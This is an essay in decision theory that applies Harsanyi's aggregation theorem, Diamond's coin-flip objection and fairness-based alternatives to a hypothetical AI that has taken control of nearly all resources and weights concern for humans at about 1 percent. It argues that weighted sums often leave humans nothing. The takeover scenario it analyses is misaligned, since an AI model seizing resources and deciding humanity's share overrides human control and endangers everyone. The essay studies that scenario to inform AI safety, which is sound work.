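# Guaranteed Share or Small Chance: What a Minor Concern for Humans Gets in a Merged AI Agent

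## Merged agents, weights, shares and chances

A merged agent is a single decision-maker that replaces several agents, or several values within one mind, and follows one decision rule. Economists and philosophers have studied such agents since the 1950s, mostly as a model of how a society should weigh its members' interests. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same mathematics to advanced AI. An AI may come out of training with many values, or several AIs with different values may combine into one. In either case, concern for living humans may have only a small weight among the agent's values.

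Suppose an AI of this kind controls nearly all resources, cares mostly about something unrelated to people, and cares slightly about people too. It might leave humans a sliver of resources for certain, draw lots and give them a small chance of everything, or give them nothing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a hopeful version in which one preference among millions or billions leads the AI to spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Even a billionth could matter a great deal. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, mainly because it would delay the AI's industrial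 expansion.

But whether a small concern becomes a small share depends on how the AI trades one value against another when the two conflict.

### Expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, based on choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method with fruit. Someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana gets 1 and a coconut gets 0. The utility of a strawberry is the lowest chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that this person would accept in exchange for a guaranteed strawberry. If that chance is 60 percent, a strawberry has a utility of 0.6. Suppose the same method gives an apple 0.3.

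The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. An even chance of a strawberry or an apple has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. An even chance of a banana or a coconut has an expected utility of 0.5. So this person prefers the second gamble to the first, and a certain strawberry to either of them. These utilities describe which gambles the person would take, so 0.6 for a strawberry and 0.3 for an apple doesn't mean that the person finds strawberries twice as pleasant.

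Not every pattern of preference fits such numbers. A pattern fits if it meets four conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
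- Independence: a preference between two options does not change when the agent mixes each, at the same odds, with the same third option.

The cases that follow depend mainly on the independence axiom. It requires a person who prefers strawberries to apples to also prefer an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut to an even chance of an apple or a coconut. It also constrains how an agent values lotteries. If an agent is indifferent between A and B, it must remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with B. The first mixture is a coin flip between A and B, and the second is B, so the agent must be indifferent between the coin flip and B. An expected-utility maximizer therefore never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its prizes, a consequence the economist Peter Diamond attacked in 1967.

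### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked what form a group's preferences can take if both the group and its members obey these axioms. His aggregation theorem has three premises, here in the slightly strengthened form that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use:

1. Each party's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
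2. The merged agent's preferences satisfy them too.
3. The merged agent respects unanimity. If every party rates one option at least as good as another, so does the merged agent, and if one of the parties also strictly prefers it, the merged agent strictly prefers it.

The merged agent therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. With one minor value, concern for humans, and one main value, the sum is w × (human-regarding utility) + (1 − w) × (main utility), where w is the weight of the minor value. Harsanyi's original unanimity premise was weaker because it covered only cases where every party is indifferent, so it allowed zero or negative weights. The stronger premise makes every weight positive.

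A comparison of two coin flips shows why the answer is a sum, rather than a product or some rule that favours the worst-off. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.3, Bob's for a strawberry is 0.6, and both put a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. On the first flip, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. On the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both flips give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Neither has reason to prefer one flip to the other, so by the third premise the merged agent must also be indifferent.

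If two coconuts count as zero on the merged agent's own scale, the first flip is worth half the value of the apple and strawberry together. The second is worth half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. Since the flips are equal in value, the apple and strawberry together are worth the value of Ann's apple alone plus that of Bob's strawberry alone.

Ann's weight is the value the merged agent gives to "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". When Bob's fruit stays the same, the merged agent must follow Ann's preferences. She would exchange her apple for a 30 percent chance of a banana, so her apple is worth 0.3 times her weight. Bob's weight is the value of "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob", and his strawberry is worth 0.6 times that weight.

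*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that people who dislike weighted sums should learn to accept them, because an AI that follows any other rule risks making a choice that everyone it serves considers worse than another option. One commenter replied that a theorem cannot compel anyone to accept its conclusion, because a person who rejects the conclusion can ask which premise to give up. That seems right, and the premise about unanimity is more open to dispute than it looks.

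### Before the draw and after it

On the first flip, Ann and Bob win or lose together, while on the second exactly one of them wins. Someone who cares about equality may see a large difference between the flips, but the proof works only because the merged agent treats them as equivalent. The unanimity premise concerns each party's chances before the draw, which is the ex ante view. The ex post view concerns what each party has after the draw.

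For humans under a powerful AI, the ex ante and ex post views differ about as much as they can. A guaranteed 1 percent share of all resources and a 1 percent chance of owning everything have the same expected size. Under a linear value, for which twice the resources are always twice as good, the two are equally good ex ante. Ex post, the lottery leaves humans with nothing 99 times in 100. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante unanimity. They can still accept unanimity about outcomes that are certain, but Harsanyi's proof then fails at the step that compares the two flips.

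### The Pareto frontier

An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if no party can gain from a change unless another loses. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, connect the frontier to weighted sums for an AI that acts on behalf of several people. If those people share the same beliefs about the world, and the AI may randomize between plans, then a plan is on the frontier exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum for some choice of weights. (Different beliefs complicate this, because the weights then shift as evidence comes in.)

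Their example is a cake that a robot can give to Alice, give to Bob or cut in half. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. In the original, Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour, which this version omits to simplify the arithmetic. A coin flip for the whole cake gives each an expected 15, which is worse for both than the 20 from a cut, so the flip is not on the frontier. If Alice's weight is w, the robot compares 30w for giving her everything, 20 for cutting, and 30(1 − w) for giving Bob everything. It cuts the cake when w is between one third and two thirds. At a weight of 1 percent, giving Bob the whole cake scores 29.7 against 20 for cutting, so Alice gets none. She has a positive weight and values her first half more than her second, but the robot cannot give her a piece smaller than half.

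At a weight of exactly one third, cutting the cake, giving it all to Bob, and every lottery between those two options tie. These lotteries form a flat stretch of the frontier. A weighted-sum maximizer can choose one of them only when they tie, and then it has no reason to prefer one to another.

### Why an AI might act on a weighted sum

*A fungibility theorem*, posted in 2013, extends the frontier argument to one agent with several values. An AI might use five tonnes of matter to save one person but let another die rather than use two tonnes. Had it reversed both decisions, it would have saved the same number of people and had three more tonnes left. An AI that cares about both people and matter has reason to stop making such pairs of choices, and it avoids them all if it trades the two at one consistent rate, which is the ratio of their weights.

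Coherence arguments, a related family, start from the axioms. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, only poorer. *There are no coherence theorems* presents the usual argument as having two premises. The first is that theorems show that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow strategies that some other available strategy beats. The second is that sufficiently advanced AIs will not follow such strategies. The conclusion is that these AIs will be representable as expected-utility maximizers. The post rejects the first premise, arguing that no theorem establishes it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence but do not imply that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms.

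The frontier argument also has a gap, which a commenter on *A fungibility theorem* pointed out. Each Pareto-optimal choice maximizes some weighted sum, but an agent that bargains among its values afresh for each new set of options may need different weights each time, in which case no single sum describes all its choices. The reply in the same thread is that an agent with a probability for every set of options it might meet can choose one plan for its whole future, and the theorem applies to that plan. But this requires the agent to plan and commit that far ahead, which is a lot to assume.

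Measurements of current language models do not settle whether a future AI will combine its values into one weighted sum. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. A single utility ranking for each model and topic predicted choices outside the fitted data with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent, though the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The two results do not contradict each other, because the second study tested judgments about somebody else's preferences.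 Nobody has observed an AI combining its values into one weighted sum, so it remains an assumption that advanced agents will.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that the small term represents the right value. *If Anyone Builds It* objects that an AI with partly humanlike values is different from one with the full set of human values at a low weight. The partly humanlike AI's other preferences might distort the small one, so that it preserves humans only after changing them to suit its preferences. The calculations below assume the optimistic case, in which the minor value is concern for humans as they are.

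### What a weight of 1 percent means

Even then, saying that the AI gives humans a weight of 1 percent does not fully describe an agent, because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. As Greaves explains, if a function u represents someone's preferences over gambles, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. If we multiply the human-regarding scale by 1,000 and leave w unchanged, the AI cares 1,000 times as much about humans.

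Let s be the share of resources that humans receive, and let the main value have a linear utility of 1 − s. Let k be the fraction that humans need to survive, here one billionth, and let the weight w be 0.01. The table gives the weighted sum for three options on four versions of the human-regarding scale, each of which puts extinction at 0.

| Human-regarding scale | Humans get nothing | Humans get k | Humans get everything | The AI's choice |
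|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at survival, and no higher after that | 0.99 | just under 1 | 0.01 | k |
| Equal to the share s, so 1 only at full ownership | 0.99 | just under 0.99 | 0.01 | nothing |
| 1 at survival, rising to 1,000 at full ownership | 0.99 | about 1 | 10 | everything |
| 0.001 at survival, rising to 1 at full ownership | 0.99 | 0.99001 | 0.01 | k |

The readings in the first two rows are the easiest to confuse. If the scale reaches 1 when humans survive, survival adds 0.01 to the sum and takes about a billionth from the main value, so humans are certain to get their small share. If the scale reaches 1 only when humans own everything, giving them a billionth of the resources adds a hundredth of a billionth to the sum and subtracts about a hundred times as much, so they get nothing.

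Those two values differ in both shape and scale. The values in the last two rows have the same shape, because both AIs are indifferent between certain human survival and a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans own everything, with human extinction otherwise. They differ only in the unit, which determines whether humans receive a billionth of the resources or all of them. On the scale of the last row, the AI in the third row gives humans a weight of about 91 percent.

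A reader's comment under the Redwood Research post describes an AI agent that fits both readings. It counts killing a human as −1, a star in human hands as +10, and a star it uses for its own ends as +1,000. Judged by stars, this AI gives humans a weight of about 1 percent, and it will never hand them a star that it could use itself. But it would count the deaths of eight billion people as −8 billion, so it would give up to eight million stars to keep them alive.

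## One prize and two claimants: Diamond's coin flip

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's theorem with a simple example. A government has one indivisible good, and two identical people, here called Ann and Bob, both want it. One policy gives the good to Ann. The other tosses a fair coin and gives it to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. A sum that gives their utilities equal weight ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

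Many people share that intuition, about burdens as well as prizes. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman called Holmes, who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly because a draw guards against partiality. A weighted sum can already take account of that benefit, because a corrupt official changes who ends up with what. Diamond went further and preferred the coin even when the official is honest and exactly one person gets the good either way.

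### The two sums

Let each person's utility be 1 with the good and 0 without it, and give each a weight of ½. Handing the good to Ann scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If a fair coin decides who gets it, each person has an expected utility of ½, so the coin scores ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. A biased coin scores the same, because if Bob's chance is p, the sum is ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p, which is ½ for every p.

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) adds a third option, in which both people win on heads and both lose on tails.

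| Option | Heads | Tails | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann outright | Ann wins | Ann wins | ½ |
| Coin, one winner | Ann wins | Bob wins | ½ |
| Coin, win or lose together | both win | nobody wins | ½ |

Fleurbaey describes an intuition that the third option is better than the second and the second is better than the first. An agent that prefers the third option to the second must give up unanimity about chances, because the two coins work like the two flips in Harsanyi's proof. Diamond's objection concerns the comparison between the first two options, where unanimity doesn't apply because Ann prefers the first and Bob prefers the second. Someone who agrees with Diamond can therefore keep the unanimity premise, but has to give up one of the axioms Harsanyi imposed on the merged agent.

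### The axiom that a preference for the coin breaks

The axiom is independence, under which an agent never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its prizes. Ann and Bob have equal weights, so the agent is indifferent between "Ann gets the good" and "Bob gets the good". Independence requires it to stay indifferent when each of these is mixed half and half with "Ann gets the good". The first mixture gives Ann the good for certain and the second is a fair coin flip, so the agent can't prefer the coin flip. The other three axioms don't rule out that preference. For example, an agent can compare all its options and rank them without cycles while still preferring the coin flip.

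The same conflict looks worse for Diamond if we compare the results one at a time. On heads, Ann gets the good under either policy. On tails, Bob gets it if the agent flips the coin and Ann gets it otherwise, and the agent regards those results as equally good. So flipping the coin never leads to a better result than giving the good to Ann, yet Diamond prefers the flip. *Fairness and risk attitudes*, a philosophical paper on this example, calls the following rule State Dominance: two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the world turns out. Anyone who sides with Diamond must reject that rule or deny that the results are equally good.

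### Nature's lottery

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a society should be at least as rational as its members, so if Ann and Bob must satisfy independence, so must the government. He also doubted that lotteries have any value for fairness. Even if they do, he argued, an official coin toss is unnecessary, because "the great biological lottery produced by nature" has already given everyone an equal chance of being born as the person who benefits.

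One of Harsanyi's examples is a policy of redistributing genes among people at random through genetic engineering. Hardly anyone would think this morally better than leaving the genes where they are. Epstein and Segal agree, but for a different reason. They argue that a random allocation of genes is fair before birth, and nature already carries one out. After birth, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so a second draw would add nothing and might make matters worse. They also repeat the economist Amartya Sen's point that a weighted sum gives the same score to the reshuffle and to leaving things alone, which Harsanyi's readers would hardly expect from the example.

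Harsanyi's reply excuses too much. Suppose the army needs one of two people who differ only in eye colour, and it conscripts whoever has green eyes. Seen from before birth, nature picks the conscript at random, so by Harsanyi's reasoning a coin toss would be no fairer. The same reasoning would justify a rule that favours one family or one skin colour.

Harsanyi's second argument for the weighted sum uses an impartial observer who does not know which member of society she will be. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) distinguish two kinds of lottery she faces: "accidents of birth", which determine who she is, and "life chances", which determine what happens to that person. If she may prefer life chances to accidents of birth, the axioms no longer require a plain sum. She can apply a curve that flattens as it rises to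 each person's expected utility, then add the results. If the curve is a square root, giving the good to Ann scores ½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5, and flipping the coin scores ½ × √½ + ½ × √½, or about 0.71.

Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, drop independence and assume instead that if two people disagree about two policies, a mixture of the policies is at least as good as the worse one. That is a mild form of Diamond's view. Combined with impartiality, Harsanyi's claim that the two kinds of lottery are interchangeable, and a strong requirement to respect each person's own preferences, it still implies the weighted sum. So a defender of the coin has to say that a real even chance is worth more to Bob than the thought that he might have been born as Ann. That seems reasonable, and Harsanyi's reply assumes the opposite without arguing for it.

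### Flipping again

Suppose the coin comes up heads. The government can now give the good to Ann or toss the coin again, which looks like the choice it faced before the toss. If tossing was better then, it should be better now, so the government would keep tossing forever. Fleurbaey traces this argument to the economist Peter Hammond, who used it in 1983 to defend expected utility for social decisions.

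Mark Machina, another economist, answered it in 1989 with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing one of them. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin reminds his mother that she said she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses to toss again because he has had his chance. Most people would side with the mother, but her refusal depends on the earlier toss. A mother with the same treat, children and options who had not yet tossed the coin would toss it. The first mother's refusal therefore violates the requirement in Hammond's argument that decisions depend only on what can still happen.

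Epstein and Segal turn her behaviour into a formula. They keep unanimity and continuity but replace independence with two weaker conditions. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between drawing them at odds of one third to two thirds and drawing them at the reverse odds. And if it is indifferent between two options about which people disagree, it strictly prefers an even draw to either of them. They prove that such an agent ranks options by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple case for two people with expected utilities a and b is

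c(a² + b²) + 2ab,

where c is at least 0 and less than 1. At c = 1 the formula becomes (a + b)², which ranks options just as a plain sum does. Below 1 it rewards a high average and penalizes a spread between the two people.

With c at 0.5, giving the good to Ann scores 0.5, a draw at odds of one third to two thirds scores 0.72, and a fair coin toss scores 0.75. If Ann wins the toss and the agent gives her the good, it completes the plan that scored 0.75. If it tosses again instead, Ann's chance, counted from before the first toss, falls to a quarter and Bob's rises to three quarters. That plan scores 0.69, so the agent does not toss again.

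This works only if the agent takes into account the chances that people had and lost. Epstein and Segal give an example of what happens when it doesn't. There is one unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money, of which a person's first is worth 2 and second is worth 1. The agent multiplies the two people's expected utilities (the formula above with c at 0, apart from a factor of 2). Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose Ann wins the health. If the agent now ignores the chance Bob had, keeping the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving Bob all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so it abandons the plan. If it calculates expected utilities from before the toss, keeping the plan scores 7 × 7 = 49 and switching if Ann wins scores 6 × 7.5 = 45, so it keeps the plan.

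Epstein and Segal leave open when the formula's count should begin and what weights apply then. An agent that starts the count before birth might agree with Harsanyi that no coin is needed, while one that starts it today tosses the coin.

### Fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome kept independence and changed the description of the results. He treated being passed over by an official as a different and worse outcome for Bob than losing a fair draw. Suppose the unfairness lowers Bob's score by 0.2. Giving the good to Ann then scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.2) = 0.4, and the coin still scores 0.5. "Ann gets it after a fair draw" and "Ann gets it outright" are now different results, so the fair coin is not an even mixture of the two outright gifts, and the argument from independence no longer applies.

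Fleurbaey notes, in a footnote about enriched outcomes generally, that independence "loses its bite" once the description of an outcome may include its history. An agent that chose in any odd way could claim that it had counted some further feature of the history. Broome's approach therefore needs a separate account of which features matter. Unfairness is a good candidate, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the judgement about fairness and very little on the axiom.

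Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, goes further and assumes that people rank the procedures themselves, such as giving the good to Ann outright or tossing a fair coin. A person's utility for a procedure need not be linear in their chance of getting the good. In his illustration, a chance p is worth √p, so with equal weights the fair coin gives a higher sum of utilities than any other draw.

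The drawback appears when a first lottery chooses the procedure, such as an even draw between "Ann outright" and "Bob outright". This draw gives each of them the same chance as the fair coin, so the usual rules of probability treat the two as the same lottery, but Karni has to treat them as different. He asks the reader to imagine people who choose a lottery over procedures before their society begins, knowing they will later remember only the procedure it picked. They would then see "Ann outright" as favouritism, so they choose the fair coin in advance. He compares them to the mother in a version of Machina's story, who can toss a coin in front of her children or in another room. She might well prefer to toss it in front of them, although their chances are the same. The benefit here seems to lie in what the children know, so an agent whose decisions nobody observes would have less reason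 to care about it.

### Judging only by results

Fleurbaey argues that an impartial agent should be indifferent between giving the good to Ann and tossing a coin between Ann and Bob. He starts with giving it to Ann and changes one detail at a time. First, a device shows the winner's name, and the agent reads it. Whether the name is Ann or Bob, an impartial agent finds the result as good as giving the good to Ann outright. Next, someone covers the name. The agent would have reached the same verdict with either name, so it should reach that verdict without reading it. A coin toss is such a device, because the way the coin leaves the hand determines how it will land. Fleurbaey concludes that Bob's even chance was a kind of illusion and that the agent should judge as an observer who knew everything would.

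He adds that the example leaves out how Ann became the winner in the first policy. If she is "the niece of the king's butler", people have good reason to prefer the coin. If an earlier coin toss picked her, the two policies look much more alike.

Fleurbaey's argument is weakest at its last step, which extends it to a truly random device. Before such a device runs, there is no fact about who will win, so even an observer who knew everything would not know the winner. Fleurbaey answers that the agent can be sure that one person will win and one will lose, and that an impartial agent needs to know nothing else. But this assumes that the agent can ignore each person's chance of winning, which is what Diamond disputed.

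His approach also allows an agent to care about inequality in the results. One version ranks options by the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. Giving Ann the prize outright and flipping an ordinary coin both score 0, because somebody always loses. A coin under which both win or lose together scores ½. The agent prefers this coin to the ordinary one even though Ann and Bob are indifferent between them, so it gives up unanimity. It may also take risks that many people would refuse. If winning means staying alive, the agent prefers an even chance that both people die to the certain death of one.

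*Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (2011) compares the rules that Fleurbaey favours with the curved sums that Grant and colleagues use to allow a preference for flipping the coin. Given some assumptions about how varied the options are, only the weighted sums belong to both families, so an agent cannot easily get the advantages of both.

### How people value chances

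The replies so far mostly concern how the agent should treat chances that Ann and Bob value in the ordinary way. *Fairness and risk attitudes* covers the case where they value chances differently. Suppose $100 can go to only one of them. Each would accept some certain sum in place of an even chance of the $100, and the agent considers the unequal split of $100 and nothing as good as giving both some equal amount. If the agent respects unanimity about chances, and Ann and Bob value risk alike, it prefers flipping a coin to choosing a recipient outright exactly when that equal amount is lower than the certain sum, which means it dislikes inequality more than they dislike risk. For example, it prefers the coin if each of them would swap an even chance for $50 and it thinks the unequal split is no better than $40 each.

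An agent that simply adds up the value to each person can still prefer the coin if an even chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If an even chance is worth 0.6 to each person, the coin scores 0.6 and giving the good to Ann scores 0.5. But in rank-dependent utility theory, the most common rival to expected utility as an account of rational choice, cautious people usually value an even chance at less than half. If it is worth 0.25 to each person, the coin scores only 0.25. *Fairness and risk attitudes* favors a theory in which a chance is itself a good, and going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. That theory also explains why people tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones.

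The proposal gives up Harsanyi's premise that each party obeys the expected-utility axioms. It can also favour a biased coin. If Ann enjoys risks and Bob fears them, giving Ann the better odds may produce the highest total. The paper accepts this result.

Experiments suggest that people care about both chances and results. In the 2013 study *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay had people decide how much to give to someone else, sometimes as a certain payment and sometimes through a gamble. Neither a concern for chances alone nor a concern for final payoffs alone could explain their choices, and a mixture of the two fits best. People who gave more money in the ordinary, riskless task were more likely to equalize chances in the risky ones, although people generally gave less when the recipient faced a risk. The mixture resembles a 1997 proposal by Ben Porath and colleagues, described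 by Fleurbaey, to add a score for fair chances to a score for fair results. The experiment tested how people share modest sums of money, so it supports Diamond's account of common intuition but doesn't show that the intuition is correct.

### When one claimant counts for less

A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum ignores how chances are spread between its parties. It might toss the coin, because tossing ties with giving the prize directly to either party, but if tossing lowers the sum even slightly, it will give the prize to one of them without a toss.

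Diamond's tie also depends on equal weights. Suppose concern for humans has a weight of 0.01, the main value has a weight of 0.99, and only one of them can have the prize. If humans have a chance p of winning it, the weighted total is 0.99 − 0.98p. Any chance for humans lowers this total, so the agent gives them none.

A preference for fair chances would not necessarily change this. Epstein and Segal's condition calls for a draw only between options the agent finds equally good, and at a weight of 1 percent the two results are far from equally good. The table shows the best chance for humans under several of the rules above, if we multiply each party's utility by its weight before applying the quadratic formula and take a weighted sum of Karni's square roots.

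| Rule | Best chance at equal weights | Best chance at w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | any | none |
| Quadratic, c = 0.5 | ½ | none |
| Square root of each chance | ½ | about 1 in 9,800 |
| Quadratic, c = 0 | ½ | ½ |

All three rules that take chances into account select a fair coin for Ann and Bob. With c at 0.5, humans get no chance until their weight passes one third. With c at 0, the formula is a product, so the weights scale every option equally and don't affect the choice. An AI that had such a rule and kept it could still give a minor value anything from no chance to an even chance.

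## Two values that both want everything

In Diamond's example only one person could have the prize. An AI can divide matter, energy and computing time as finely as it likes, so it could give humans 1 percent of them without drawing lots. But if both of its values are linear, it has no reason to do so.

*Moral public goods are a big deal*, an article from Forethought, a research group that studies how a future with advanced AI might go, gives a reason to take linear values seriously. Very rich people soon satisfy every wish that takes only a limited amount of resources, and any linear wishes they have then determine how they spend the rest. The article is about people, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that controls nearly everything.

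### A share and a chance of the same size

Let each value's utility run from 0, when it has no resources, to 1, when it has all of them. If humans get a share s for certain, the human-regarding utility is s and the main utility is 1 − s. The weighted sum is

(1 − w)(1 − s) + ws.

Suppose the AI instead draws lots and gives humans everything with probability s. The sum is w if humans win and 1 − w if they lose, so its expected value is s × w + (1 − s) × (1 − w). This equals the sum when humans get a guaranteed share s. So at every weight, the AI is indifferent between giving humans 1 percent of everything and giving them a 1 percent chance of everything.

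It would be easy to conclude that humans get one or the other. But the AI can also give them nothing, and the expression becomes clearer on this point if we rewrite it as

(1 − w) − (1 − 2w)s.

When w is below one half, 1 − 2w is positive, so increasing s lowers the total, whether s is a share or a chance. With w at 0.01, the three options score as follows.

| Option | Main utility (expected) | Human-regarding utility (expected) | Weighted sum |
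|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get 1 percent for certain | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9802 |
| Humans get a 1 percent chance of everything | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9802 |
| Humans get nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

The 1 percent share adds 0.0001 to the sum through the human-regarding term and subtracts 0.0099 through the main term. A smaller share doesn't help, because the gain and the loss shrink in proportion and the loss stays 99 times as large.

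In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers two AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples, where the paperclip AI has twice as much power. He notes that if neither minds risk, both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a fight for everything with those same odds of winning. He also suggests adding their values together with weights of 2 and 1, and takes this to mean that two thirds of resources go to paperclips. But if a paperclip and a staple need the same amount of metal, a single agent that maximized this sum would make only paperclips, because the metal would score 2 as a paperclip and 1 as a staple. To get the two-thirds split, the AIs would have to agree on it before they merged, or the merged agent would have to follow another rule.

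The expectation that a small concern gets a small share may come from how people spend money. Forethought notes that we can model people today as spending a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, whatever its price. Logarithmic utilities produce this pattern. If s is humans' share of resources, an AI that maximized 0.99 × log(1 − s) + 0.01 × log(s) would choose s = 0.01, so a weight of 1 percent would give humans 1 percent of resources. The AI would also refuse a gamble that gave everything to one side, since the logarithm falls without limit as the other side's share approaches zero.

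Utilities can also curve the other way. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. It would rather have an even chance of all the matter within reach than a guaranteed half, because half the matter makes a brain worth only a quarter as much. He thinks such agents are rare. If the human-regarding value had this shape, the AI would rate the 1 percent chance at 0.9802 and the 1 percent share at about 0.9801, but it would still prefer to give humans nothing.

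### Why weighted sums favour extremes

Engineers face the same problem when they trade one design goal against another. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that adding objectives together tends to produce extreme solutions, and attributes this to the shape of the Pareto frontier. If we plot main utility against human-regarding utility and the frontier bulges outward, every point on it is best for some pair of weights. If it curves inward, only its two ends can be best.

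Two linear values that compete for the same resources have a straight frontier, which runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An AI that maximizes the weighted sum will choose one of the ends unless the weights are equal. Even a moderate bulge in the frontier changes this. On a frontier shaped like a quarter circle, where the squares of the two utilities add up to 1, an AI with w at 0.01 would choose a main utility of about 0.99995 and a human-regarding utility of about 0.0101. Tomasik's weights of 2 and 1 would give paperclip and staple utilities in exactly that ratio, so his reading of the sum is correct for this curve. Because of the bulge, the first concessions to the minor value reduce the main utility very little, whereas with linear values and only one kind of resource, every concession reduces it at the same rate.

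### The tie at equal weights

At w = 0.5 the term 1 − 2w is zero, so the total is 0.5 for every value of s. The AI is then indifferent between giving humans everything, nothing, half, or any chance of everything. Something outside the sum has to decide which it does, such as a tie-breaking rule, an earlier promise, or the order in which the AI happens to consider its options.

Ties of this kind are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that for almost every choice of positive weights, any two options that tie for the best weighted total also match on each objective. (They minimize costs, but the result is the same for maximizing utilities.) The exceptions have a combined size of zero, and with two objectives they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result holds for any set of options. For two linear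 values that compete for one kind of resource, the only exception is a weight of one half.

A messy training process would be very unlikely to give an AI exactly equal weights. Two equally powerful AIs that merged might choose equal weights on purpose, but a tiny error would break the tie. If the weight on humans is w = 0.499, giving the main value everything scores 0.501 and giving humans everything scores 0.499, so humans get nothing.

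### Many small rivals

The threshold is one half only when a single value has all the remaining weight. Suppose concern for humans has a weight of 1 percent and the other 99 percent is spread evenly over 990 linear values, each of which calls for a different use of resources. Each of those values has a weight of 0.1 percent. Using all the resources for one of them scores 0.001, while using them all for humans scores 0.01, so humans get everything.

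Forethought gives a similar example. A million people each own a galaxy. Each of them can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", a good that everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium. Acting alone, they would all simulate themselves. If they all switched to consensium, each would lose one galaxy of simulations, gain a million galaxies of consensium, and be 1,000 times better off. A dictator with the same tastes who owned all the galaxies would fill them all with simulations of himself.

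An agent that merged these million people at equal weights would make the switch without negotiation, because it would add up a million small concerns for the same thing. An AI formed from many AIs might likewise add up a slight concern for humans that they all shared. This seems to be the best case for humans under linear values, though it requires the AIs to mean the same thing by that concern and not to share some other goal more strongly. Forethought points out that the values of different agents may have nothing in common, and that a goal they do share may be worthless.

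The case looks worse if concern for humans is one of millions of separate preferences, as in the hopeful version that If Anyone Builds It describes. An AI with linear preferences would give everything to whichever preference gained the most weighted utility per unit of resources, rather than a millionth of the universe to each. There is no particular reason to expect that preference to be the one about humans.

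### An AI that is unsure of its weights

Suppose an AI is uncertain how much weight humans should get, and assigns a 70 percent probability to 0.1 and a 30 percent probability to 0.9. A cautious person in this position might give humans some resources in case 0.9 is right.

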